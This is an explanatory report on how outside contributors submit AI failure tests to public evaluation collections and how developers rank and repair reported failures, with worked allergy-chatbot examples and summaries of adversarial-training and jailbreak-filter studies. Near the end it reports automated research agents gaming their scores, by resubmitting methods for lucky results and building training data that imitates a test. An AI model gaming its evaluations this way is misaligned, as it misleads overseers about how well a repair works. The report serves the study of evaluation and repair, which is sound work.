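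The scoring template determines whether a response counts as correct. "Match" accepts a response that begins with the correct answer, and "Includes" accepts one that contains the answer anywhere. "FuzzyMatch" accepts a response if either the response or the correct answer contains the other. For questions with many acceptable answers, a contributor could use a second model as the judge and give it written instructions. OpenAI recommended that people also label the correct verdicts by hand, so that a further test could compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. A good judge should agree with the human labels nearly every time.

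OpenAI did not accept tests that needed custom code, so the password finding would have been hard to submit. It depends on a server with files, a permission error and a password for the agent to find. The researcher could have turned it into a written question about what an agent should do with a stray password, but a model may answer that question correctly and still use the password while carrying out a task.

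The last step was a pull request, a proposal on the code-sharing site GitHub to add files to someone else's project. Linmj-Judy's *tasks and metrics for Biomedicine from lmj*, a pull request on a copy of the repository, contains OpenAI's form for these proposals, with the description fields still blank. OpenAI wanted each evaluation to have a single theme, a clear standard for the right answer and, from April 10, at least 15 examples. The task had to be one that a human could do but GPT-4 failed. If GPT-4 scored above 90%, OpenAI would probably reject the submission.

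For OpenAI to accept a test with 15 examples, GPT-4 had to miss at least two, since 14 out of 15 is 93%, which was too high. But if GPT-4 could answer 95% of all questions of some kind, it would still miss two or more of 15 randomly chosen ones about 17% of the time. OpenAI could therefore accept a test for a weakness that barely existed, and a later model might score better on it by chance.

The threshold also excluded rare failures, however dangerous. A model that gives forbidden instructions 3% of the time scores 97% on a test for them, so OpenAI would probably have rejected the test. It was mainly looking for tasks that its models did badly but were capable of doing well.

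### What contributors got in return

When GPT-4 had a waiting list, OpenAI offered early access to people who contributed good evaluations. OpenAI's *Evals*, a version of the repository's introduction from that period, describes this as a limited-time offer and warns that OpenAI will ignore spam. OpenAI noted on the submission form that even an accepted submission did not guarantee access, because it had received so many submissions.

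A submission had to be one that GPT-4 did badly on, but most contributors couldn't use GPT-4 to check. OpenAI told them to test on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ran the submissions on GPT-4 for them. One contributor wrote 93 questions that each asked a model to pick out the one malicious file path from a list with 5, 10 or 20 harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 18.3% right. After a few manual tries, the contributor guessed that GPT-4 would get about 80%, but said they would need access to check.

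Someone who wants access to a new model has a reason to find questions it will get wrong, whether or not they matter to users. Another submission asked the model for the next line of famous Russian poems. The contributor argued that this would test cultural knowledge and make the model more useful around the world. That may be true, but getting a line of Pushkin wrong does far less harm than giving bad medical advice, and OpenAI's criteria did not ask contributors to estimate harm.

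Contributors also released their data under the MIT licence, which lets almost anyone reuse it, and OpenAI reserved the right to use it to improve its services. OpenAI could therefore train a model on a submitted test. A higher score on that test would then be weak evidence that the training had fixed the failure beyond the test's own examples.

### A small submission, and how its scoring could mislead

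The allergy failure would suit the OpenAI format because testing it requires only text. Suppose a contributor notices that a chatbot misses nuts when the name of a dish doesn't mention them, such as the almonds in marzipan or the peanuts usually found in satay sauce. She writes 30 questions, 20 about dishes the guest should avoid and 10 about safe ones.

| Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
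| My guest is allergic to nuts. Can she eat marzipan? | No |
| My guest is allergic to peanuts. Can she eat chicken satay? | No |
| My guest is allergic to nuts. Can she eat plain boiled rice? | Yes |

She chooses the Match template, so a response to the marzipan question is correct if it begins with "No". The model answers the 20 questions about unsafe dishes as follows:

- 12 responses begin with "No" and explain the danger. The rule correctly passes them.
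- 4 begin with "Unfortunately" and explain the danger. The rule fails them, although the advice is good.
- 4 begin with "Not a problem" and recommend the dish. The rule passes them, because the first two letters of "Not" are "No".

The model scores 80%, and it did give safe advice in 16 of the 20 cases. The score is right only by accident, so nobody who looks at it alone will suspect a problem. The four answers recorded as failures are good, and the four dangerous answers were recorded as passes. If an engineer trains the model to begin its warnings with "No", the score will rise to 100%, but the chatbot will still recommend the same four dishes.

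Requiring the whole word "No" wouldn't be enough, since a response could begin "No problem". A better version of the question would tell the model to reply only with AVOID or SERVE, and the rule would accept only an exact match. OpenAI uses this approach in its documentation for a later testing product, where a model sorts support tickets and must reply with only "Hardware", "Software" or "Other". Responses other than AVOID or SERVE should be counted separately, because they show a failure to follow the format, not a lack of knowledge about nuts.

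One-word answers have a drawback too, because real users get a paragraph and the model might make the mistake only when it writes one. A second model could judge full responses instead, but if it fails to identify peanuts as an ingredient in satay, it will pass the same bad advice. The contributor can prevent this by giving the judge the hidden ingredient for each dish.

Both versions need the ten safe dishes, because a model that warned against everything would otherwise score 100%. With the safe dishes included, it scores 20 out of 30, or 67%, and the engineer can see that the chatbot has become useless to anyone planning dinner.

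### Did any submission change a model?

In 2023, OpenAI's introduction to the repository included the sentence "OpenAI staff actively review these evals when considering improvements to upcoming models." The sentence was also in a copy that Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, made in May 2025. OpenAI did not promise in this statement to reply to contributors, fix the failures or say what it changed.

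Nobody has established that any submission changed a model. OpenAI may well have used some of them, since its terms allowed this and it already used Evals in its own development. To show publicly that one did change a model, OpenAI would have to name the submission and describe the change that followed. A higher score from a later model would not be enough, because newer models do better on most tests whether or not anyone worked on the weakness being tested.

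By 2026, OpenAI seemed to have little interest in using the repository to collect failures. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 145 open issues and dated the last code change to December 2024. A February 2026 listing, SourcePulse's *evals by openai*, put the latest change about three months earlier and counted 12 pull requests in 30 days. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI Evals* gives an update date of April 2026, but that may be when the listing was updated, not the code. These sources are weak, but they suggest that outsiders were still proposing changes to a project that OpenAI rarely updated.

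OpenAI also gave the name Evals to a separate product, a dashboard and programming interface that customers used to test their own applications. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it was winding this product down, and recommended an open-source tool called Promptfoo. The product became read-only on October 31, and OpenAI set its shutdown for November 30. The notice covers the dashboard, the interface and their graders but doesn't mention the GitHub repository, so people can still download the old tests.

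OpenAI's later public repositories mostly contain its own work. It released *simple-evals* to show how it had calculated its published scores, and says there that it isn't accepting new evaluations. It stopped updating the collection for new models in July 2025. *Frontier Evals* contains the code for two of OpenAI's harder tests, PaperBench and SWE-Lancer, with instructions for running them but no procedure for submitting others.

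### BIG-bench

OpenAI's idea had a predecessor in BIG-bench, which researchers at Google and elsewhere began in 2021 as a collection of tasks they thought would be too hard for the language models of the time. Anyone could propose a task through a pull request, and reviewers discussed the proposals in public. The project's 2022 paper, *Beyond the Imitation Game*, describes 204 tasks on subjects from linguistics to chess, and has about 450 authors.

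Contributors of accepted BIG-bench tasks became co-authors of its paper. This probably appealed more to academics than early access to a model would have, and it gave them a reason to write tasks they would be willing to defend under their own names. They received credit when the paper was published, without having to wait for a developer to fix anything. BIG-bench also accepted tasks with their own code, including programs that exchanged several messages with the model, so it could test some failures that didn't fit OpenAI's templates.

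BIG-bench was better suited to measuring progress across many models than to getting a particular model fixed. A developer that ran all 204 tasks would learn where its model was weak, but the project didn't rank the weaknesses by harm or assign anyone to follow up on them.

### Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is one of the most active evaluation repositories. It uses Inspect, UK AISI's free framework for running evaluations. Allaire writes in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that the institute built the collection with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. The collection covers subjects such as coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and safeguards. Tests can include tools and a simulated computer, so the researcher could submit her password finding here as a working test.

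The Inspect Evals repository began in May 2024 as a set of examples and grew to more than 120 evaluations. For two years, contributors sent their code to the maintainers, who put it through a long quality check before adding it. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, this stopped working partly because evaluations need fixed versions of other software to give the same results over time, and different evaluations need conflicting versions. The checks also discouraged people from submitting, although they made the evaluations more reliable. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), the maintainers had already concluded that evaluations need more specialized infrastructure and more statistical rigour than ordinary software does.

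On May 8, 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations and became mainly a register. Authors now keep the code in their own public repositories and submit a small file that points to one exact version of it. Automatic checks confirm that the version exists and that the name isn't already in use. For new entries and important changes, Claude checks that the code can run, matches its description and doesn't do anything malicious, such as stealing passwords. Contributors who think an objection is wrong can appeal to the maintainers, who can overrule Claude.

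Claude reviews evaluations that people may use to test Claude, which is slightly awkward, but the risk of bias seems small because the checks concern the code and its description, not whether a test makes a model look bad. A more important weakness is that neither Claude nor the automatic checks have to confirm that the answers are correct. Evaluations can be registered without following the maintainers' advice on validity and scoring, although the maintainers plan to show users how well each one follows it. Many faulty tasks passed expert review in SWE-bench Verified, so people should read a registered test carefully before they report a failure based on it.

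Corrections in the register also take two steps. The author first fixes the code in her own repository, then someone has to open a pull request that points the register to the new version. Until then, users who follow the register's instructions get the old error. The delay arises because the register uses fixed versions, which let two people run exactly the same test months apart.

Existing evaluations in the repository are still repaired directly. The maintainers say in Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* that they welcome bug fixes and updates. UK AISI released *inspect-evals 0.30.0* on November 23, 2026.

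Developers don't have to respond to an evaluation in the register, but a submission may reach them indirectly. *Inspect Evals*, a page on the charity fundraising site Manifund, lists UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the users. All three test models under arrangements with developers, so they could take a result to a developer's engineers. Most of the uses the page lists are more technical, such as checking that equipment works before a testing exercise or making sense of an unusual result. Some users also modify the evaluations to study evaluation awareness.

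UK AISI has stricter rules for tests it adds to its own suite for autonomous systems. Its *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires contributors to use Inspect and follow a set code structure, and the institute can refuse submissions that don't meet the required standards. This takes more work than registering a test, but the contributor knows which organization wants to use the test.

### EleutherAI, Hugging Face and EvalEval

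EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness. Despite the name, it includes a large collection of academic tests as well as the code for running them on many different models. Anyone can propose a new task or a correction on GitHub, and the maintainers review it. They ask contributors to compare a new task with the original implementation, if there is one, since small differences in wording or scoring can change the result. Hugging Face used the harness for its Open LLM Leaderboard, which it retired in 2025.

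Hugging Face now also collects results on the pages of individual models. Any user can propose a score through a pull request, and the site labels it as coming from the community. The model's owner can close the proposal and hide the score. This lets developers easily remove mistakes, but also unfavorable results, which the submitter would then need to publish elsewhere.

The EvalEval coalition, a group of researchers who study how people evaluate AI, has a related project called Every Eval Ever. It gathers results from leaderboards, papers and test runs into one format, with details of the model and the settings. This could help a developer see that its model fails in one harness and passes in another. However, an engineer who saw a score of 80% on the allergy test still wouldn't know which four dishes to investigate unless the contributor also supplied the individual responses.

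| Collection | Who may submit | Who reviews | How people correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Evals | Anyone, without custom code | OpenAI staff | A pull request and a new version number |
| BIG-bench | Anyone, during the project | The organizers and other contributors, in public | Comments and pull requests on GitHub |
| Inspect Evals | Anyone with a public repository that meets the technical rules | Automatic checks, Claude and the maintainers | The author fixes the code, then someone updates the register |
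| EleutherAI's harness | Anyone | EleutherAI's maintainers | A pull request and a new version of the task |
| Hugging Face's model pages | Any user, with results | The model's owner can close a proposal | A new pull request, or removal by the owner |
| EvalEval's Every Eval Ever | Anyone with results in the right format | Automatic format checks and the project's maintainers | A corrected record |

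None of these collections obliges a developer to respond. OpenAI Evals came closest because OpenAI both reviewed the submissions and trained the models, but it promised only to look at the submissions and use its judgment. The others depend on developers choosing to run the tests. A contributor who wants a failure fixed should therefore send the developer the result, a few failing transcripts and a link to the test.

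### Can a public test stay out of training data?

A public repository makes a test easy to reproduce but also raises the risk of contamination, because developers collect much of their training data from the public internet. Developers and evaluators commonly reduce this risk in three ways.

#### Canary strings

A canary string is a long, random sequence of characters that the author of a test puts in every file of the test. Because the sequence should appear nowhere else, a developer can search its training data for it and remove any file that contains it. BIG-bench popularized this method. Outsiders can also give a model the beginning of the string. If the model can complete it, the model has probably trained on text that included the string.

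A canary string works only if developers look for it, and it doesn't protect copies made without it, such as a few questions translated or pasted into a blog post. Outsiders can check whether a model completes the string, but this test is also imperfect. A model could have learned the string from a web page about canaries without seeing the questions, and a model that can't complete it may still have seen them.

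OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report that parts of BIG-bench, a shared repository of evaluation tasks, had accidentally got into the model's training data. The company found this during its own checks and left BIG-bench out of its published results. BIG-bench's canary string didn't keep the tasks out of training, but OpenAI's admission at least stopped people from treating a contaminated score as valid.

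#### Gated access

The owner of a gated test makes people log in, and often accept conditions, before they can download it. This keeps out web crawlers that collect training data. Users of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, are asked not to post the questions online as readable text.

Gating works better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. One careless user can publish the questions, and the owner may never find out who. A developer's engineers can usually get access too, since they need it to run the test. Gating also hinders small research groups if the owner approves requests slowly or accepts only people from well-known institutions.

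#### Private test sets

Secret questions, such as those MLCommons holds in reserve, protect a score better than canary strings or gated access, but engineers can't use them to fix the model. The protection is weaker for online models because running the test sends the questions to the developer's servers, and the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep or use them.

A developer may have access to a test that is described as private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many people learned this only after OpenAI announced a striking result on the test in December 2024. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not easily check this, so keeping the problems private protected the test much more from other developers than from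 OpenAI.

The sensible compromise for someone who wants a failure repaired is to publish only part of the test. The contributor with 30 allergy questions could publish ten, including a few safe dishes, with a canary string and a clear scoring rule. This would give an engineer enough to reproduce the mistake. She could keep the other 20 for later, provided she doesn't run them on the developer's servers before the repair.

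## How a developer turns a reported failure into a repair

Suppose the contributor with the allergy test sends the developer her ten public questions and some transcripts. She writes in her summary that when a dish contains nuts but its name doesn't show it, the chatbot recommends the dish to people with nut allergies about 20% of the time. After an engineer reproduces the failure, the developer has to decide how soon to deal with it and how thorough the repair should be.

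### Ranking the report

The developer prioritizes the report by severity, frequency, reach and ease of repair. Severity is how much harm one failure can do, which here includes a fatal allergic reaction. Frequency is how often the model fails when the situation arises, here 20% of the time. Reach is how many people encounter that situation. If users ask about dishes with hidden nuts 5,000 times a week, the chatbot gives about 1,000 dangerous answers.

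A layout bug that spoils 200,000 answers a week reaches far more people but should rank lower, because a badly formatted table doesn't injure anyone. Ease of repair matters more when two failures are equally serious. If five days' work would prevent 1,000 dangerous answers a week and thirty days' work on another flaw would prevent 1,500, the quicker repair prevents 200 weekly failures per day of work and the slower one only 50. This arithmetic works badly for catastrophes, because it would put a jailbreak that helps one person a year to make a biological weapon near the bottom of the list. Developers therefore need a separate rule that makes such reports urgent however rare the failure is.

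Outsiders can estimate a failure's severity and frequency, but usually only the developer knows how many people it affects. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* that many organizations still sort feedback by hand or without a fixed method. They list automatic ranking of feedback as an unsolved problem.

A developer may decline a report even though the failure is real. Someone else may have reported it already, or the developer may be about to replace the model with a version that doesn't have the flaw. The developer may have intended the behaviour, or the fault may lie in another company's product. Sometimes the only repair would do more damage than the failure. A reporter who learns which reason applied can decide whether to send more evidence, go to another company or publish.

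### One case or the whole class

Chang and colleagues argue that developers should repair the whole class of failures behind a report, and they support this with a simple mathematical model. If an engineer only teaches a chatbot that marzipan contains almonds and then closes the report, the chatbot might still recommend satay to someone with a peanut allergy.

A product has M hidden failures, which fall into K classes of equal size. In each round, a random use of the product may expose one failure, and engineers try to fix it. A patch for that single failure works with probability p, and a repair of its whole class works with probability q. When only s failures remain, the chance that a round exposes one of them is s/M, so the last few take longest to find. The expected number of rounds needed to fix everything is:

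- Single patches: (M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)
- Class repairs: (K/q) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

With 1,000 failures in 100 classes, single patches that work 50% of the time need about 15,000 rounds, while class repairs that work 33% of the time need about 1,600. Class repairs would still need fewer rounds than single patches if they worked only 4% of the time. The backlog of known but unfixed failures peaks at about 250 with single patches and about 70 with class repairs.

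The model assumes that a successful class repair fixes every failure in the class and that no repair brings back an old failure. Real repairs often miss some failures and bring back old ones. Chang and colleagues also give a real example, in which a Tesla hit a parked fire engine in 2023 and another failed to respond properly to a parked school bus in 2025. They infer that Tesla had patched only the fire-engine case. The example is weak evidence because they base this inference on finding no more reports of fire-engine crashes, and because the 2025 article they cite describes a test with child-sized dummies.

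They accept that a quick patch is right in an emergency, or when failures have little in common. For the allergy failure, the developer could warn about marzipan immediately and work on hidden ingredients over the following weeks.

### Six possible responses

The responses below are ordered roughly from shallowest to deepest, except for delay, which comes last because a developer can combine it with any of the others. The times are approximate and include testing, which often takes longer than making the change. A system prompt is the standing instructions that the product gives the model before each conversation.

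| Response | What the developer does about the allergy failure | Rough time | What it can break | Does it carry over to the next model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the documentation | Warns that the chatbot can miss hidden allergens | Hours | Nothing in the model, but people who don't read the warning remain at risk | As text, though it may no longer be accurate |
| Change the system prompt or product | Tells the model to list a dish's ingredients before answering, or adds an ingredient lookup | Hours to days | Unrelated answers, since the model reads the instruction in every conversation | The text does, but the next model may follow it differently |
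| Add or retrain a filter | Blocks answers that recommend a dish containing the user's allergen | Days | Harmless answers that the filter misjudges | Usually, because the filter is separate from the model |
| Add post-training examples | Trains the model on good answers about hidden allergens | Days to weeks | Related behaviour, such as advice about safe dishes | The examples do, if the developer uses them again |
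| Change the reward or training environment | Stops rewarding confident answers that ignore the ingredients | Weeks to months | Good habits that the old reward encouraged | Yes, if the next model trains with the new reward |
| Delay release | Holds back a new model until one of the other repairs works | As long as the repair takes | The schedule, and any improvements that users would have had | No |

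A system prompt protects only the products that use it. Another company that builds a recipe app on the same model will probably write its own instructions, and its users will still get the dangerous advice. Post-training reaches these users too, because it changes the model itself.

Developers sometimes have to change the reward because adding examples can leave the cause of a failure in place. If the scorer used in reinforcement learning favors short, cheerful replies, "Enjoy the marzipan!" may earn a higher reward than a careful warning about almonds. Engineers could add good examples, but another round of training on the old reward could weaken their effect. A new reward has its own loopholes, though. If it penalizes every missed allergen warning but doesn't penalize needless ones, the model may learn to add warnings to every reply.

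Delaying a new chatbot's release protects users only from flaws the current one doesn't have. If the current one gives the same bad advice, a delay leaves people using it for longer.

### From one failure to training data

If the developer chooses post-training, it has to turn a few transcripts into many examples.

#### Find the class

The marzipan failure might concern almonds, nuts or anything that the name of a dish doesn't reveal. An engineer can find out by asking neighbouring questions. Suppose she gets these results:

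| Type of question | Wrong answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nut allergy, and the dish's name mentions nuts (almond cake) | 0 |
| Nut allergy, and the name doesn't mention them (marzipan) | 4 |
| Fish allergy, and the name doesn't mention fish (Caesar dressing, which often contains anchovies) | 5 |
| "What is in this dish?", with no allergy mentioned | 0 |

The failure extends beyond nuts. The last row also suggests that the model has the right information about the ingredients but doesn't always use it when it gives advice, so training it to check the ingredients first could work. If it had got the ingredients wrong, a lookup tool might have been a better repair.

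Software can help with this search. Anthropic describes a method called abstractive red-teaming for finding categories of user requests that reliably make a model behave out of character. An engineer would still have to judge whether a category such as "questions about dinner guests" describes the cause of the failure or only where it appeared.

#### Generate variants

Combining fifty dishes, five allergies and four ways of asking gives 1,000 questions. A language model can write them quickly, but somebody has to check the answer key, since recipes vary and the model may invent ingredients.

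Like the contributor's test, the set needs some safe questions. The most useful ones differ from a dangerous question in one detail. "My guest is allergic to nuts. Can she eat marzipan?" becomes a safe question if the allergy is to shellfish. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar method in a project on hate speech. For about half of the entries in the project's later rounds, the people writing test sentences also made a minimally edited version with the opposite correct label. Such pairs make it harder for a model to succeed by reacting to one word, such as "marzipan".

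#### Write or select better responses

Cooks or dietitians could write the 1,000 answers, but that would take a long time. A stronger model could write them if the developer has one. The developer can also ask the chatbot each question several times and keep the answers that pass a check against the ingredient list. If the chatbot answers a difficult question well 30% of the time, the chance of at least one good answer in eight attempts is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%.

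The developer can also use the bad answers in preference training, which pairs a good answer with a bad one to the same question and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. For the marzipan question, the pair might be "No, marzipan is made from almonds" and "Not a problem, it's a lovely choice."

#### Train, then check for harm

Engineers usually mix the new examples with ordinary ones. Kiela and colleagues cite work on question answering in which a model trained only on questions designed to fool it got worse at ordinary questions, while a model trained on both kinds did as well on ordinary questions as before, or slightly better.

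Suppose the training reduces dangerous answers about hidden allergens from 20% to 2%, but raises needless warnings about safe dishes from 1% to 15%. With 5,000 questions a week about dangerous dishes and 100,000 about safe ones, the repair prevents 900 dangerous answers a week and adds 14,000 needless warnings. Users who see too many needless warnings may start to ignore the real ones. The engineer should probably add more safe dishes to the training data and train the model again.

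The developer also needs to run tests that have nothing to do with food. Kiela and colleagues warn that developers who concentrate on the latest weakness can end up with a model that has forgotten what it learned earlier, and they recommend keeping the tests from every earlier round. The developer should also set aside some variants before training, to test the model on questions it hasn't seen.

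### What happens when developers learn from failures in rounds

Researchers studied this process on simpler models well before chatbots became common. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write statements that fooled a model. The model had to read a passage and decide whether a statement followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. One passage said that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat and contrasted them with ranged weapons, but the model accepted the statement that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. Other people checked which answers were correct, and the researchers trained a new model on the results. They did this three times and collected more than 160,000 training examples.

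The table shows how a model called BERT performed on test questions from each round as its training data grew. The last column is an ordinary test of the same skill. Guessing would score about 33% on each round.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 86.3% |
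| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 86.3% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 85.6% |

BERT rose from zero to 44.2% on the round 1 test, but it started at zero because the researchers had built that test entirely from its mistakes. RoBERTa, a stronger model, scored 47.6% on the same test without any training on round 1. Gains on later rounds are better evidence that a repair spreads to new failures, and training on round 1 added only 3.7 points on round 2 and 0.5 on round 3.

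A further comparison shows that the model did learn from the examples. Nie and colleagues trained two versions of RoBERTa on the same amount of data, but for one version they replaced some of the ordinary examples with examples from the three rounds. That version outscored the other by 73.3% to 48.0% on round 1, 42.4% to 24.8% on round 2, and 40.5% to 31.1% on round 3. Its scores on ordinary tests stayed about the same. Examples that had fooled the model and passed human checks were much more useful for training than unchecked ones.

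Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether this method would beat ordinary data collection if it went on longer. They used ten passages and three groups of paid writers. Each group wrote 550 statements in each of 20 rounds. One group wrote without seeing a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Experts wrote a separate test of about 1,000 statements without trying to fool any model.

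For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. By round 20, the model trained on statements aimed at its own changing weaknesses scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. People scored 93.2%. Each statement that fooled a model cost about twice as much to collect, but Wallace and colleagues considered these statements better value in the long run.

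The examples also helped a newer model, ALBERT. It scored 69.1% before training on any of the new data, 83.1% after training on the ordinary statements and 85.8% after training on those aimed at the changing model. Old failure reports can therefore be of some use to a developer building a new model. But on two tests with different material, none of the three collections gave a clear advantage. Similarly, the allergy examples might improve advice about many dishes without helping with dangerous combinations of medicines.

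Dynabench was a platform for running such rounds on several tasks. In its hate-speech project, trained analysts spent four rounds writing posts that a filter misjudged. The final filter scored 94% on an independent set of tests, and Kiela and colleagues report substantial improvement over the rounds. This is weaker evidence than Wallace and colleagues' experiment because the report includes no comparison with a filter trained on the same amount of ordinary new data.

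### Repairing a filter from one example

A developer that has just learned of a jailbreak can't wait for 20 rounds. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a filter could adapt after seeing one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. They asked a language model to summarize how each example worked and write up to 1,000 similar ones with different harmful requests. They then trained a filter on these variants and on harmless requests, and tested it in front of three models.

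The filter cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same types by 99.6% on average, and that of altered versions it had not seen by 93.6%. Across both kinds of test, 12% of jailbreaks succeeded when the filter trained only on the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set, including the variants. Another defense, which used text patterns to recognize jailbreaks, also did well on the original types but much worse on the altered ones.

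The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. That result may be too favourable, because Peng and colleagues took the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. They acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result. People who know how the defense works may also be able to design jailbreaks that avoid it.

Rapid repair depends on the developer noticing a failure before it does much damage. Peng and colleagues write that the method suits failures whose harm builds up slowly and may be inadequate where one answer can cause serious harm. The allergy failure is hard to classify because most bad answers do no harm but a single one can kill. A filter added quickly would protect later users but not the person whose reaction prompted the report.

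### Automating the repair

AI agents can now do much of the engineering. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fixes safety failures in models by training them, with little human help. It reduced failures involving sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. A larger study from Anthropic's fellowship program, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested automated repair on ten kinds of failure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The paper's title makes a narrower claim than the blog version's, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and fits the evidence better.

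For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and shared the results. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test questions as training data. A separate monitor read their code before each attempt.

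The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five tests at once. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If the allergy chatbot improved from 80% to 95%, it would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

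According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the original model in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. An engineer who trains a chatbot against only the contributor's ten questions should expect the same problem.

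Most methods resembled the procedure for the allergy chatbot, and 74% used the model's own answers to build training data. Larger training sets did not improve the scores.

#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and Chen's team carried out and scored the proposals. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human method.

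This comparison favours the agents. They could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers had one attempt. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so it was probably partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved a score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Anthropic's comparison for deception also favours the agents. They closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20%, but the 85% averages the best method from each run, while the 20% averages all the human proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

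Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct, and suggest that people choose the tests and refine what the agents find. The cost makes this attractive. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost up to $960 for 48 hours, not counting the processors, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

#### A test on a larger model

To test whether the agents' repairs would work on a model as large as the ones developers sell, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

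The small number of examples is encouraging for developers who want to act on a few reports. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing its score on the same automated audit that produced the 65%, so the figure may overstate the broader improvement. The checkpoint had also received some safety training already. And the audit covered only the ten chosen failures, while the released model's training had to prepare it for many others.

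#### What automation leaves out

The check for side effects could miss substantial damage. It rejected a method only if the new model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original's. On a test with 500 questions, a drop in score from 80% to 74% would pass because the intervals would still overlap. The study did not measure most other abilities or check whether the repairs lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

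Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but ten built training data that imitated a test. None of these attempts became a reported result. The researchers warn that later agents might hide their cheating better.

The agents also need a test to work on. Chen and colleagues leave to future research the job of turning a few failure transcripts into a realistic test, so a contributor who writes 30 good allergy questions has done work that the agents in this study did not. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated safety research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Clear tests reduce this risk, but somebody still has to decide what they cover. If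 the allergy test includes only nuts, an agent could score perfectly while the chatbot still recommends Caesar dressing to someone who is allergic to fish.

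## What outside findings have changed in released models

A developer can know exactly how to fix a reported failure and still not fix it. When a model changes, it is often hard to tell whether an outside report contributed. Suppose the next version of the allergy chatbot stops recommending marzipan to people with nut allergies. The new version may simply be better at applying information about food, or a restaurant chain that pays for the chatbot may have demanded allergen warnings, even though the contributor who sent in her questions would naturally credit her report.

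### Four tests of influence

An outside finding very probably caused a change if the case passes four tests:

1. The developer received the finding before it made the change.
2. The developer names the finding as a reason for the change.
3. A retest shows that the system behaves differently.
4. Other causes are unlikely.

According to NIST, the US standards agency, the British AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart, which later became CAISI, shared their findings on o1 with OpenAI before the company released the model in December 2024. OpenAI therefore had a chance to act on the findings, but the timing doesn't show whether it did.

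The developer's own explanation is better evidence, because its staff know why they made a change. But they also have an interest in how the change looks. A company may credit an outsider for work it had already planned in order to seem responsive, or present a change that an outsider prompted as its own idea in order to seem competent.

A retest is most useful when the same people run the same test before and after the change. It can show that the system changed, but not why. Ruling out other causes requires judging what the developer would have done without the report, which nobody can observe. But if engineers fix an obscure flaw the day after an outsider describes it, the report is almost certainly the reason.

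These tests can also miss a finding's influence. If a developer fixes a flaw without announcing the fix or mentioning the person who reported it, there is no public evidence of why the developer made the change.

### Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that uses websites and other software on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two new security flaws that CAISI found in the released version in July 2025. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for them.

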